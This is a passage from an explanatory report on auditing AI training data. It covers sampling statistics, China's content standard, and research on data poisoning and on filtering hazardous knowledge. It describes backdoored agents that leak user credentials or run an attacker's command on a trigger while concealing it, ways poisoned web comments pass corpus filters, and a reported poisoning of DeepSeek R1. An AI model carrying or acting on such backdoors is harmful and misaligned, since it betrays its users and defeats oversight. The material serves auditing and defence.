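In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the corpus into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. Requiring 4,000 items for each type of data is a basic version of this. An auditor could also divide the corpus by language, supplier, date or classifier score. If the auditor sampled 2,000 items from each of the two groups above, clean results in both would put the limit at 0.15% for each.

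The auditor must then weight the results to describe the whole corpus. If 100 of the 2,000 chemistry documents are bad (5%) and one of the 2,000 general documents is (0.05%), the estimate for the corpus is

0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.05% ≈ 0.1%

Dividing the 101 bad documents by 4,000 would give 2.5%, which is 25 times too high. To get the most precise figure for the whole corpus, the auditor should make each group's sample proportional to its share of the corpus multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), using a small pilot sample to estimate p, rather than split the sample equally. With the rates above, the chemistry sites would get about 360 of the 4,000 items, or nine times their share of the corpus.

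Weights also matter when a developer trains on some documents more often than others. In the earlier example, forum text made up 1% of the stored tokens but 3.9% of the training tokens, because the developer used it four times. Suppose all documents are the same length and the only bad ones are 2% of the forum documents. Bad documents then make up 0.02% of the stored corpus but almost 0.08% of the training tokens. An auditor can allow for this by choosing random positions in the token sequence used in training and reading the document at each one. Repeated and long documents then come up more often.

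GB/T 45654 counts "data items" without defining the term and does not require weighting for repeats. A novel and a one-line comment could each count as one item. The right way to count depends on the purpose. For images that are illegal to possess, the number of stored files matters, even if they were rarely used in training. For estimating how strongly some content influenced the model, that content's share of training is more useful.

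### When reviewers and classifiers are wrong

The formulas so far hold only if reviewers recognise every bad item. If they recognise only a share R, the chance of finding at least one falls to 1 − (1 − pR)ⁿ, and the limit after a clean sample rises to about 3/(nR). With an R of 80%, the limit rises from 7.5 million documents to 9.4 million. Reviewers may also flag harmless items. If they wrongly flag 1% of them, they will report about 40 bad items in a sample of 4,000 from a clean corpus.

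An auditor can measure both kinds of error by mixing in items whose correct label is known, without telling the reviewers which they are. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 known bad items, their recall is 80%, give or take 8 points. Having two people read each item independently shows how often they disagree, but doesn't reveal mistakes they both make.

Software makes the same errors on a larger scale. A tenth of a 10-billion-document corpus is a billion documents, so chance variation hardly affects China's 10% check. But a larger sample doesn't correct for the bad documents a classifier misses. If a classifier finds 40% of the bad documents and never flags a harmless one, a corpus with 5% bad documents will appear to have 2% and will just meet the 98% pass rate.

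An auditor could estimate the classifier's recall by running it on the same 4,000 items that people read. If reviewers had found 160 bad items, the estimate would be the share of those 160 that the classifier flagged. Appendix B sets a pass rate for each check but does not require this comparison.

### Who fixes the list and draws the numbers

These calculations assume an honest random draw from a complete sampling frame, which is the list the auditor samples from. If a developer leaves a supplier's archive off the list, no sample, however large, will contain documents from that archive. The auditor therefore has to compare the list with purchase records, crawl logs and the total number of tokens used in training. The auditor also has to state whether the list covers the raw corpus, the filtered one or the one the model was trained on.

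Whoever draws the random sample can also influence the result. A corpus with 4.5% bad content has about a 7% chance of passing China's hand check on a single random sample. A developer that privately drew ten samples and reported only the cleanest would pass about half the time without reporting any false figures.

The auditor should have the developer fix the frame, perhaps by publishing a hash of it, before choosing a seed, the starting value from which a program generates the random numbers. If the developer knew the numbers before fixing the frame, it could replace the documents at those positions. Anyone with the seed and the frame can repeat the draw later.

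Any item the developer can't produce should stay in the results as unresolved. If 40 of the 4,000 items are missing, they are 1% of the sample, so a clean result for the other 3,960 no longer supports a limit of 0.075%. Replacing them with other items would let a developer keep a document out of the sample by deleting it.

China's TC260 rules let a provider do its own assessment or hire a third party. For an internal assessment, at least three people must normally sign the report: the provider's legal representative, the head of the safety assessment and the head of its legal part. GB/T 45654 applies to providers and serves as a reference for regulators and third-party institutions. DeepSeek, Baidu, MiniMax and Alibaba's cloud company helped draft it. The signature requirement makes the signatories answerable for a false report, but it does not prevent anyone from drawing a second sample.

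### Enforcement

The standard supports a filing system that the Cyberspace Administration of China runs for AI services able to shape public opinion. TC260 tells providers to submit their assessment reports when they file, so the regulator may be judging a sample that the developer drew. The Cyberspace Administration of China (2026) counted 1,245 filed services by 31 October 2026, along with 955 registered applications that call a filed model.

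Police have since inspected some of these companies. The cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security published its 2026 findings on 6 December. More than 60% of the inspected companies had problems with how they sourced, labelled or used training data (Faisal, 2026, *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms*). One leading developer had relied entirely on suppliers to vet and train its outsourced labelling workers. The bureau did not name any companies or say how many it had inspected, and it announced no penalties. Nobody can apply the 60% figure to all 1,245 services without knowing how the police chose which companies to inspect.

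The bureau also said that filing is an entry procedure, not proof of safety, according to National Business Daily's *Generative AI Safety Needs Us All to Maintain It* (2026). The bureau warned that if a company cannot show it has carried out a written policy, inspectors may treat the policy as evidence of poor management. Neither account of the inspections mentions police drawing their own samples of training data.

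Other evidence of compliance comes mainly from the authorities. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports the internet regulator's statement that services including ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen had tightened their review of training content. Outsiders can check little of this. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers. Those results concern the finished models, and companies may have run other tests privately. In *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translates Chinese standards, says it is unclear how far companies will follow them while rushing to develop new models.

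### What counts as harmful

Appendix A of GB/T 45654 lists 31 risks, of which 29 define "illegal and unhealthy" content. The first eight are violations of "socialist core values". They include promoting terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography, but also inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and "harming the national image". Nine more concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern individual rights such as privacy. No item names instructions for biological or chemical weapons, although "endangerment of the physical or mental health of another" might cover them.

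The keyword rules concentrate on political content and discrimination. A developer's list should contain at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each of the first eight risks and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. The rules set no minimum for the other categories, which ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* takes as a sign that political moderation is the priority. A keyword check is therefore likely to find a larger share of a sample's banned political writing than of its stolen trade secrets. The 2024 document was stricter about sources and barred developers from training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules.

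Two auditors could review the same 4,000 documents without error and reach opposite conclusions because they define bad documents differently. Suppose 30 of the documents promote violence and 150 attack Communist Party rule in ways the standard prohibits. An auditor applying the Chinese list would count 180 bad documents, or 4.5%, and fail the corpus. An auditor who considered the 150 legitimate political argument would count only 30, or 0.75%, and pass it. If the developer then removed all 180, the second auditor might object that the removal had skewed the corpus politically. A larger sample would reduce the margin of error in both figures but would not close the gap between them.

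Appendix B combines all the risks into one pass rate, which hides this disagreement. An auditor could instead report a separate count for each category, along with the reviewers' instructions and examples of borderline decisions. Someone who rejected the political category could then leave it out and still use the count of 30.

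## Poisoned documents: 250 in a corpus of billions

China's standard limits the share of bad content in a corpus. That limit suits harms that grow with the share, but an attacker who wants to plant a backdoor may need only a fixed number of documents, however large the corpus is.

### The same number at every size

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training data. In the standard runs, each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion for the largest. In other runs, models of the two smallest sizes trained on half or twice as many tokens.

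The poisoned documents taught the model to write gibberish when it saw a trigger phrase and to write normally otherwise. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it straight after pretraining. They compared the model's output with and without the trigger using perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise was above 200 at every model size by the end of training.

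The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. They made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard dataset, more than 20 times as large a share, but the effect was no stronger. Larger models train on more clean text, which could dilute the poison, but they also learn more from each example. Clean text rarely contains the trigger, so more of it probably weakens the association only slowly.

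Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two smaller sets of experiments. In the first, they resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even as their share of the data ranged from 0.1% to 5%. In the second, they fine-tuned a finished chat model (trained it further on a small dataset) to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

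The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic post-training, and they found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Anthropic, whose staff took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the trend holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on nearly 60 times as many tokens as the researchers used for their largest model. The researchers also put the poisoned documents straight into the training data, so an attacker would have to publish more than 250 for that many to get past a developer's filters.

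### Harder behaviours take more poison

Research from 2026 supports the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, but it does not support the figure of 250. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. The model was an agent that carried out tasks by running commands. The backdoor made it leak the user's credentials once the system date reached a chosen year, while telling the user only about the legitimate work.

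No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even where those examples made up almost half of the training set. Success became common from about 1,000. Chance played a large part near that boundary, where four runs that differed only in random seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%. The clean examples mattered mainly for keeping the backdoor hidden. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, 20 of the 27 backdoored models also leaked credentials on more than 2% of requests without the trigger, which would make them easier to catch.

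In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested what Souly and colleagues had left open. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run an attacker's command when the trigger appeared. The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted the prompts on which it produced the command at least once.

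With 250 poisoned documents, the attack failed completely in all five runs, on models of 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters. With 2,500 documents in a corpus of 100 billion tokens, the largest agent produced the command on 1.4% of prompts. Each of these results comes from a single training run. With poison at 0.1% of tokens, or roughly 500,000 short documents, the figure averaged 10.5% over three runs for a trigger made of rare characters. For a trigger that could occur naturally in the user's request, it was 92.7%.

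The natural trigger worked more often on larger models, succeeding 13.1% of the time on the smallest agent, 51.9% on the middle one and 92.7% on the largest. Hu and colleagues therefore expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, though nobody has run the experiment at that scale. The poisoned models also scored about as well as clean ones on capability tests and almost never produced the command without the trigger, so an auditor running ordinary tests would have had no reason to suspect them.

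The poisoned share does matter for a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models predict clean text as the share of poison grows. They found that the relative rise in perplexity, Δ, roughly follows

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

where ε is the poisoned share, and C and a vary with the model's size and how far training has gone. They used larger shares than backdoor researchers do, because they were studying overall damage. At a share like 0.00016%, an auditor should not expect to see any visible loss of quality.

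### How a comment could reach the corpus

Attackers can plant text on pages they do not own by posting comments. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often such a comment would end up in a finished corpus. They scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl snapshot for comments. To avoid harming real websites, they worked on stored copies of the pages, replacing comments with their own text and running the copies through the extraction and filtering steps used for Dolma 3, the Allen Institute's open corpus.

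| Stage | Share that gets through | Left from 1 million pages |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and similar features | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,300 |

Multiplying the shares gives about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker would have to post on about 190,000 pages to get 250 of them into the corpus, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. Advertisements would not work, because their text does not appear in the pages that crawlers save.

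The 0.13% figure depends on an attacker being able to post wherever comments appear. In a larger count by the same team, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments (23%) had a form that accepted posts without an account. If an attacker could use only those, the estimate would fall to about 0.03% and the attacker would need more than 800,000 pages. The test comments were also short, averaging about 38 words, while the poisoned documents in the study by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments would contain far less poisoned text than 250 of those documents. Other developers' filters may also be stricter or more lenient than Dolma 3's.

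Graf and colleagues then tested whether text of this kind changes a model. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included short passages favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped. When the passages made up 0.1% of tokens, this rate rose by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest and the largest model. Instruction tuning, the stage of post-training that uses demonstrations, removed most of the effect, especially in larger models. The smallest model kept 7.4 points of the increase (about 40%), and the largest kept 2.6 points (about 14%).

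Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger models keeping more of the backdoor. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which trend would hold for a frontier model. One tested a mild preference that appears without any trigger, and the other tested a fixed command that the clean post-training data was not especially likely to contradict.

At least one person appears to have poisoned a leading model from outside the company that built it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) reports that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and that users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails.

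### Looking for 250 documents in 10 billion

Suppose an auditor wants to find 250 poisoned documents in a corpus of 10 billion. They make up a share p of 0.0000025%, or one in 40 million. By the sampling formula given earlier, the auditor needs 3/p random draws for a 95% chance of meeting at least one:

3 ÷ (2.5 × 10⁻⁸) = 120 million

Reading 120 million documents at a minute each would take about 1,000 person-years. An auditor who sampled the 4,000 items that China's standard requires would have a one in 10,000 chance of drawing a poisoned document. If readers recognise only half of the poisoned documents they see, the required sample doubles to 240 million.

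Software can scan every document, but a scan with a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag 10 million harmless ones. Even if it also caught all 250 poisoned documents, only one flagged document in 40,000 would be poisoned, and reading all the flagged documents would take people more than 80 years of full-time work.

A second, independent classifier with the same false positive rate would cut the harmless documents to 10,000, which a person could read in about a month. If each classifier caught 90% of the poisoned documents, about 200 of the 250 would remain. In practice, two classifiers often make the same mistakes, so the reader would have more documents to check and could find fewer poisoned ones. But an auditor who only wants to know whether someone attacked the corpus does not need to find every poisoned document. Ten documents from unrelated websites that all link the same odd phrase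 to the same behaviour would be enough to start an investigation.

Removing the poison is harder, because the developer has to get the number of surviving poisoned documents below the number needed to plant a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne calculate how much poisoned text an attacker would have to supply to beat a very accurate filter. They imagine a model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens, and assume that 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each would be enough.

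| Recall of the filter | Documents needed for 250 to get through | Tokens | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 25,000 | 29 million | 0.000029% |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 287 million | 0.00029% |

Using the average length that Souly and colleagues report would raise the token counts by almost half, to 42 million and 420 million. The calculation also assumes a false positive rate of zero, which is unrealistic for a filter this sensitive.

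The table makes filters look weaker than they are, because shares of a 100-trillion-token corpus are always tiny. If 250 poisoned documents reached a filter with 99% recall, two or three would survive on average, and in the experiments even 100 were too few for the attack to work. To get 250 past the filter, an attacker would need about 25,000 to reach it, a hundred times as many. At the 0.13% survival rate for comments, that would mean posting on about 19 million pages.

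That protection depends on the filter missing documents at random. If the 1% it misses are all of one kind, such as fluent technical prose, an attacker who writes only that kind loses no documents to the filter. Gibberish is probably easy to find, because a language model can flag highly improbable text. But the most effective documents in the experiments by Hu and colleagues read like ordinary technical writing.

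*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test of several anomaly detectors and a language model judge on 100 poisoned examples that read naturally, mixed with 5,040 harmless ones. Most configurations found none of the poison, and the best one missed more than half. About one example in 50 was poisoned, compared with one in 40 million in the auditor's corpus. Some poison may be impossible to recognise by reading, and *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tests defences against such an attack even when the defender knows exactly how it works.

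### Where each document came from

An auditor can learn a lot about the risk of poisoning by checking who could add text to the corpus and when, even without identifying any poisoned documents. The check starts with the provenance record, which Banerjee and Aarne say should also name the model that wrote each synthetic item.

With those records, the auditor can focus on text that strangers could have written, such as comments, wiki pages and public code. Suppose 3.4% of the 10 billion documents come from pages with comments, and all 250 poisoned documents are among them. The auditor then needs about 4 million random draws instead of 120 million. A scan with a 0.1% false positive rate flags 340,000 harmless documents instead of 10 million.

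Provenance records also help once someone has found a suspicious document. The auditor can pull everything that arrived from the same website, account or supplier around the same date and check it for the same odd phrase. Without those records, the auditor would have no obvious place to look next.

Graf and colleagues suggest that developers extract comments separately from a page's main text so that they can filter the two differently. If the extraction program merges them, an auditor looking at the finished corpus can't tell which words the site's owner wrote. The origin is even harder to trace after a model rewrites the page. When the team had a model paraphrase poisoned pages, about 1% of the gibberish survived, but 65% of the claims that one company was better than another did. The record for a synthetic document should therefore also point to the page it came from.

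Dated snapshots let an auditor see what changed on a page. Common Crawl keeps its old crawls, so the auditor can compare the developer's copy of a page with an earlier copy that the developer never controlled. Graf and colleagues propose flagging pages where new user-submitted text appears between crawls. Most new comments are harmless, and a new page has no earlier version to compare, so the method helps an auditor choose which pages to examine more closely. A sudden burst of similar additions across unrelated sites would be much stronger evidence of poisoning.

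Snapshots matter even more for datasets that consist of links, such as LAION-5B. Graf and colleagues describe earlier research showing that someone could buy lapsed web addresses that published datasets still pointed to, and so control what later users downloaded. If a dataset's builders record a hash of each file when they first list it, anyone who downloads the file later can detect a change.

### Who could change the data

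Employees and intruders can add poison after the crawl, when it no longer has to pass every filter. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storage that nobody can overwrite, approval by more than one person for any change to a dataset, and regular checks that files still match their recorded hashes. They want the filters protected the same way, because an attacker who quietly weakens a filter can send poison through it.

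An auditor can test these controls much as a financial auditor tests payments. The auditor picks logged changes at random and asks who made each one, who approved it and why. The auditor then compares the stored data before and after a processing step and asks for the log entry that explains each difference.

Exact comparison can find documents added during filtering that sampling would miss. A filter should only remove documents, so every document in its output should also be in its input. If the developer keeps a hash of each document before and after filtering, a program can compare the two lists and find 250 additions among billions as easily as it would find a million. Steps that rewrite text change every hash, so the method fails there unless the log links each new document to its original. It also cannot detect poison that came in with the crawl, because those documents were already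 in the filter's input.

### Planting known bad samples

An auditor can test a filter by planting documents it should catch, which Banerjee and Aarne call canary testing. They propose it mainly as a way to detect tampering, since someone may have altered the filter if it starts missing samples it normally catches. The same test can also measure the filter's recall, just as known items are used to measure the recall of human reviewers. To support a claim of 99.9% recall at 95% confidence, the auditor would have to plant about 3,000 samples, and the filter would have to catch them all.

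The result of a test with planted documents applies only to poison that resembles them. A filter that catches 3,000 pages of gibberish may still pass every page of persuasive prose, so the auditor should plant several kinds of poison and report the result for each. The staff who run the filter should not know which documents are planted. The auditor must also keep any planted documents the filter misses out of the model's training data. The simplest way is to run the test on a copy of the pipeline.

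Graf and colleagues' study of comments could serve as a model. They inserted their samples into saved web pages at the start of the process and counted how many remained after each stage. An auditor with access to a developer's private extraction program and filters could do the same and find out whether 0.13% is too high or too low for that developer.

### Starting from a suspected behaviour

Searching a corpus for any kind of poison is harder than searching it for data that would cause one particular behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne list the narrower search as an open problem, but think it more tractable because there may be few behaviours bad enough to worry about. For example, an auditor might check whether anything in the corpus teaches a coding agent to send files to an unfamiliar address.

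The agent backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted depended on a fixed web address that the poisoned documents had to contain. An auditor who knew the address could find them all with a search index like those built for open corpora. If the address were unknown, the auditor could list the web addresses that appear in commands in the corpus and examine any obscure one that appears on many unrelated pages.

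Monitoring the finished model can give the auditor the phrase to search for. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that inspects each command before an agent runs it. It caught every malicious command in their test, but those commands were all identical, and it also flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. If a monitor like this stopped an agent from contacting an unknown address, the auditor could search the training data for that address and use the provenance records to see how it got there.

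A search can also find nothing when the model is poisoned. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models secret responses that appeared nowhere in the training text. A clean search therefore rules out only direct poisoning, in which the documents contain the words the auditor is looking for.

Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the documents before the defender inspects the data and the model. If the developer keeps the corpus and its records after training, an auditor can search the corpus again whenever someone reports a new trigger or builds a better detector.

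## Checking a claim that dangerous knowledge was filtered out

Some developers say they removed hazardous biological or chemical material from their data before pretraining. A sample of the filtered corpus would probably contain none of this material even if the filter had missed tens of thousands of documents, so an auditor also has to test the filter. Illegal images are easier to check for because child-protection organisations keep lists of known files, and no such list exists for hazardous science.

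Two groups published experiments on this kind of filter in August 2025. Both trained some models on filtered data and others on unfiltered data, then compared the models' knowledge.

### The Deep Ignorance filter

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters. The main stage of pretraining used 500 billion tokens of web text from about 410 million documents. A shorter final stage used 50 billion tokens, with many more scientific papers. In place of real weapons instructions, the study used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology that is close to dangerous knowledge but fairly harmless in itself, and 24,453 papers on the same topics.

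Their filter first checked web documents against a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms. To build the list, a language model extracted terms from about 15,000 of the papers, and the team discarded those that were also common in general biology. About 92% of the web documents contained fewer than two of the listed terms and passed without further checks. A small classifier then scored the remaining documents and removed those above a threshold.

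The "strong" version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more terms, 8.42% of documents in the main stage and 9.36% in the final one. The "weak" version did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it kept documents that the classifier cleared, so it removed only 4.96%. Running both steps on all the data would have added 0.83% to the computation used in training.

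| Training data | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, choices hidden | General knowledge, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Guessing would score 25% on either hazardous-biology test. For the first, the team removed 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the answer choices alone. The second presented each answer choice separately, and software checked which one the model gave the highest probability. Filtering lowered scores on the second test to about the level of guessing and did little harm to general knowledge.

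Models trained on data from the two filters scored 1.4 points apart on the multiple-choice test, a gap that chance could easily produce with 868 questions. Yet one filter had removed almost twice as many documents from the final stage as the other. An auditor with only these scores could not have told which filter was stricter.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing biology by fine-tuning them on the WMDP papers. The filtering held up for as many as 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas attackers can usually undo safeguards added after pretraining within several hundred steps. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already had a suitable dataset. O'Brien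 and colleagues expect the dataset to be harder to get, since WMDP's creators spent more than $200,000 on their datasets and tests.

An auditor with access to a model's weights could use the same attack as a test. A model that has only learned to withhold something tends to recover it after a little fine-tuning, so slow recovery suggests that the model never learned the material. But slow recovery does not prove that a filter was responsible, because actively suppressing knowledge during training can also slow it. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) suppressed medical knowledge while pretraining a billion-parameter model on a filtered corpus. To catch up with a model trained on unfiltered data, that model needed over 20 times as much medical text as one trained with filtering alone.

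Filtering did not stop models from using dangerous knowledge supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. A model with a search tool could presumably use hazardous pages in the same way. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen topics, stopped models from using the abstracts. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the abstract.

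### Anthropic's experiment

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes tests at Anthropic of filters for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers had no labelled documents, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. For the harmful documents, a version of the model trained to be helpful without refusing answered WMDP questions. The harmless documents were answers to ordinary science questions.

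They compared classifiers by F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged documents that are truly harmful:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The best classifier was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions, with an F1 of 0.96, but it was too expensive to run on the whole corpus. The team instead used a much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, which scored 0.94. At the threshold they chose, filtering lowered the trained model's accuracy on the hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model's lead over guessing shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8. Chen and colleagues report this as a 33% reduction, which is correct but sounds much larger than a drop of 2.9 points. They found no significant loss on tests of harmless abilities.

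The team also tried adding the larger classifier as a second step. This classifier had the best F1 score on the synthetic documents, so an auditor relying on F1 scores would have recommended adding it. But with it, the filter no longer reduced hazardous knowledge and even seemed to increase it slightly. Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

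They also read some of the flagged documents and found that these contained the kind of material they wanted to remove. That is evidence of good precision, but it doesn't show how much the filter missed. An F1 of 0.94 is compatible with any recall from about 89% to 100%.

### What developers say about deployed models

Developers say much less about how they filter the training data for the models they sell. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had filtered the pretraining data of its open-weight model for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes that statement and a complaint from Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, that the big labs are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining.

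The documents from 2026 are mostly vaguer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* describes the model's text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". Anthropic's June system card for *Claude Fable 5*, a report on the model's training, abilities and risks, mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". An auditor could not test either statement, because neither names a category of material or gives a measure of success.

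Even a promise to remove harmful content may not cover weapons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says its team filtered pretraining data "for harmful content", but it lists only personal data and sexual material. It leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" for the future. In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says it removes illegal content through "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking", but does not mention biology or chemistry. Much hazardous science is legal to publish, so a filter for illegal content could let it through.

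Opus 5 may have seen less text containing dangerous knowledge. In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says the model is weaker at cyber offence and biological threats "in part by avoiding relevant training". That could mean that Anthropic filtered the text or that it left out certain reinforcement learning tasks.

For its most capable models, Anthropic relies at least partly on safeguards outside the training data. Its *System Card* (1 September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two as configurations of the same model. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic evidently thinks the model can still do some biology tasks that need to be blocked, whatever the filters removed.

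### The 50,000 documents a good filter leaves

Suppose a corpus of 10 billion documents contains one million hazardous ones. If the developer's filter has 95% recall, it will miss 50,000 of them, twice the number of papers O'Brien and colleagues used to teach their filtered models the missing biology. Those 50,000 documents would probably teach a model less when scattered through the corpus than in a concentrated fine-tuning run, but nobody has measured how much less for a frontier model.

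Suppose an auditor tries to estimate the filter's recall by reading samples of the documents it removed and the documents it kept. If the filter also removes 1% of harmless documents, it removes about 101 million documents in all, of which nearly 1% are hazardous. A sample of 4,000 removed documents would include about 38 hazardous ones, enough for a rough estimate of how many the filter caught. But only about one in 200,000 kept documents is hazardous, so a sample of 4,000 would almost certainly contain none. At 95% confidence, the 9.9 billion kept documents could still include up to 7.4 million hazardous ones, so the filter's recall could be anywhere from 11% to 100%.

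Testing the filter directly takes far less reading. If the auditor runs 400 known hazardous documents through the filter and it catches 380, its recall is 95%, give or take about 2 points. In this corpus, that would mean the filter missed roughly 29,000 to 71,000 hazardous documents. To narrow the margin to 1 point, the auditor would need about 1,800 test documents.

The test documents have to resemble the real ones, as with planted poison. O'Brien and colleagues measured their blocklist's recall at 98%, but mostly on papers from the collection that had supplied its terms and on versions of them rewritten as articles, lectures and exams. They also included about 7,700 web documents labelled by another model, but the blocklist had already caught these, so they could not reveal hazardous pages that used none of the listed terms. They did not measure the filter's accuracy on the training corpus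 itself because labelling enough documents would have been too hard. Instead, they inferred from the models' near-random scores that recall was high enough.

Someone other than the filter's designers should build the auditor's test set, which should include forum posts, lecture notes and text in languages other than English. The developer should not see the test set in advance, because it could then tune the filter to those documents. The auditor should also report recall (the share of dangerous documents the filter catches) for each category, because a filter that catches 99% of biological material and 60% of chemical material would average about 95% if 90% of the test set were biological.

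### Thresholds, exceptions and samples

A good classifier can still remove very little if the developer sets a high threshold. The *Deep Ignorance* classifier removed 4.96% of the documents in the final stage at a threshold of 0.0105, but only 2.02% at 0.5. Chen and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.939 for their classifier. Thresholds are not comparable across classifiers, so the auditor needs the recall and false positive rate at the threshold the developer used.

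In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and deliberately flipped some of their classifier's labels. Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Lowering the threshold for removing text can make up for a poor classifier, because it catches more of the unwanted text, but the model then loses more harmless knowledge too.

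The auditor should also ask which data never went through the filter. A developer might filter its web crawl but not a licensed journal archive, or might filter the main stage of pretraining but not the synthetic textbooks it adds at the end. O'Brien and colleagues applied their blocklist even to the practice questions they used in a side experiment. A useful record would list the filter and threshold the developer applied to each source.

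Exceptions to filtering can last a long time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the exception lasted eleven months, according to the company's risk report of August 2026. Those filters screen conversations with the model, not its pretraining data, but a similar exemption for one trusted data supplier could let hazardous text into a corpus.

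Reading the documents a filter removed shows what it responds to. O'Brien and colleagues published random examples of the documents their classifier removed, including a news story about oil prices during the Covid pandemic, an article on a basketball tournament cut short by the pandemic, and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. They concluded that the false positive rate was probably high. A developer that reports removing 8% of its corpus may mostly have removed pages like these.

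The auditor should sample the kept documents most heavily where the filter is likely to have missed dangerous material, such as among those that scored just below the threshold or contained exactly one blocklist term.

Some methods deliberately leave hazardous text in the stored corpus. In one of Rathi and Radford's methods, the model still reads the unwanted tokens as context but is not trained to predict them. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that steers knowledge of a chosen subject into a dedicated part of the model, which developers can then remove. This method outperformed filtering when some documents were mislabeled. An auditor who searched only the stored files could wrongly conclude that either model had learned everything in them. To check these methods, the auditor needs the token labels and the training code.

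### Can auditors see the list of dangerous topics?

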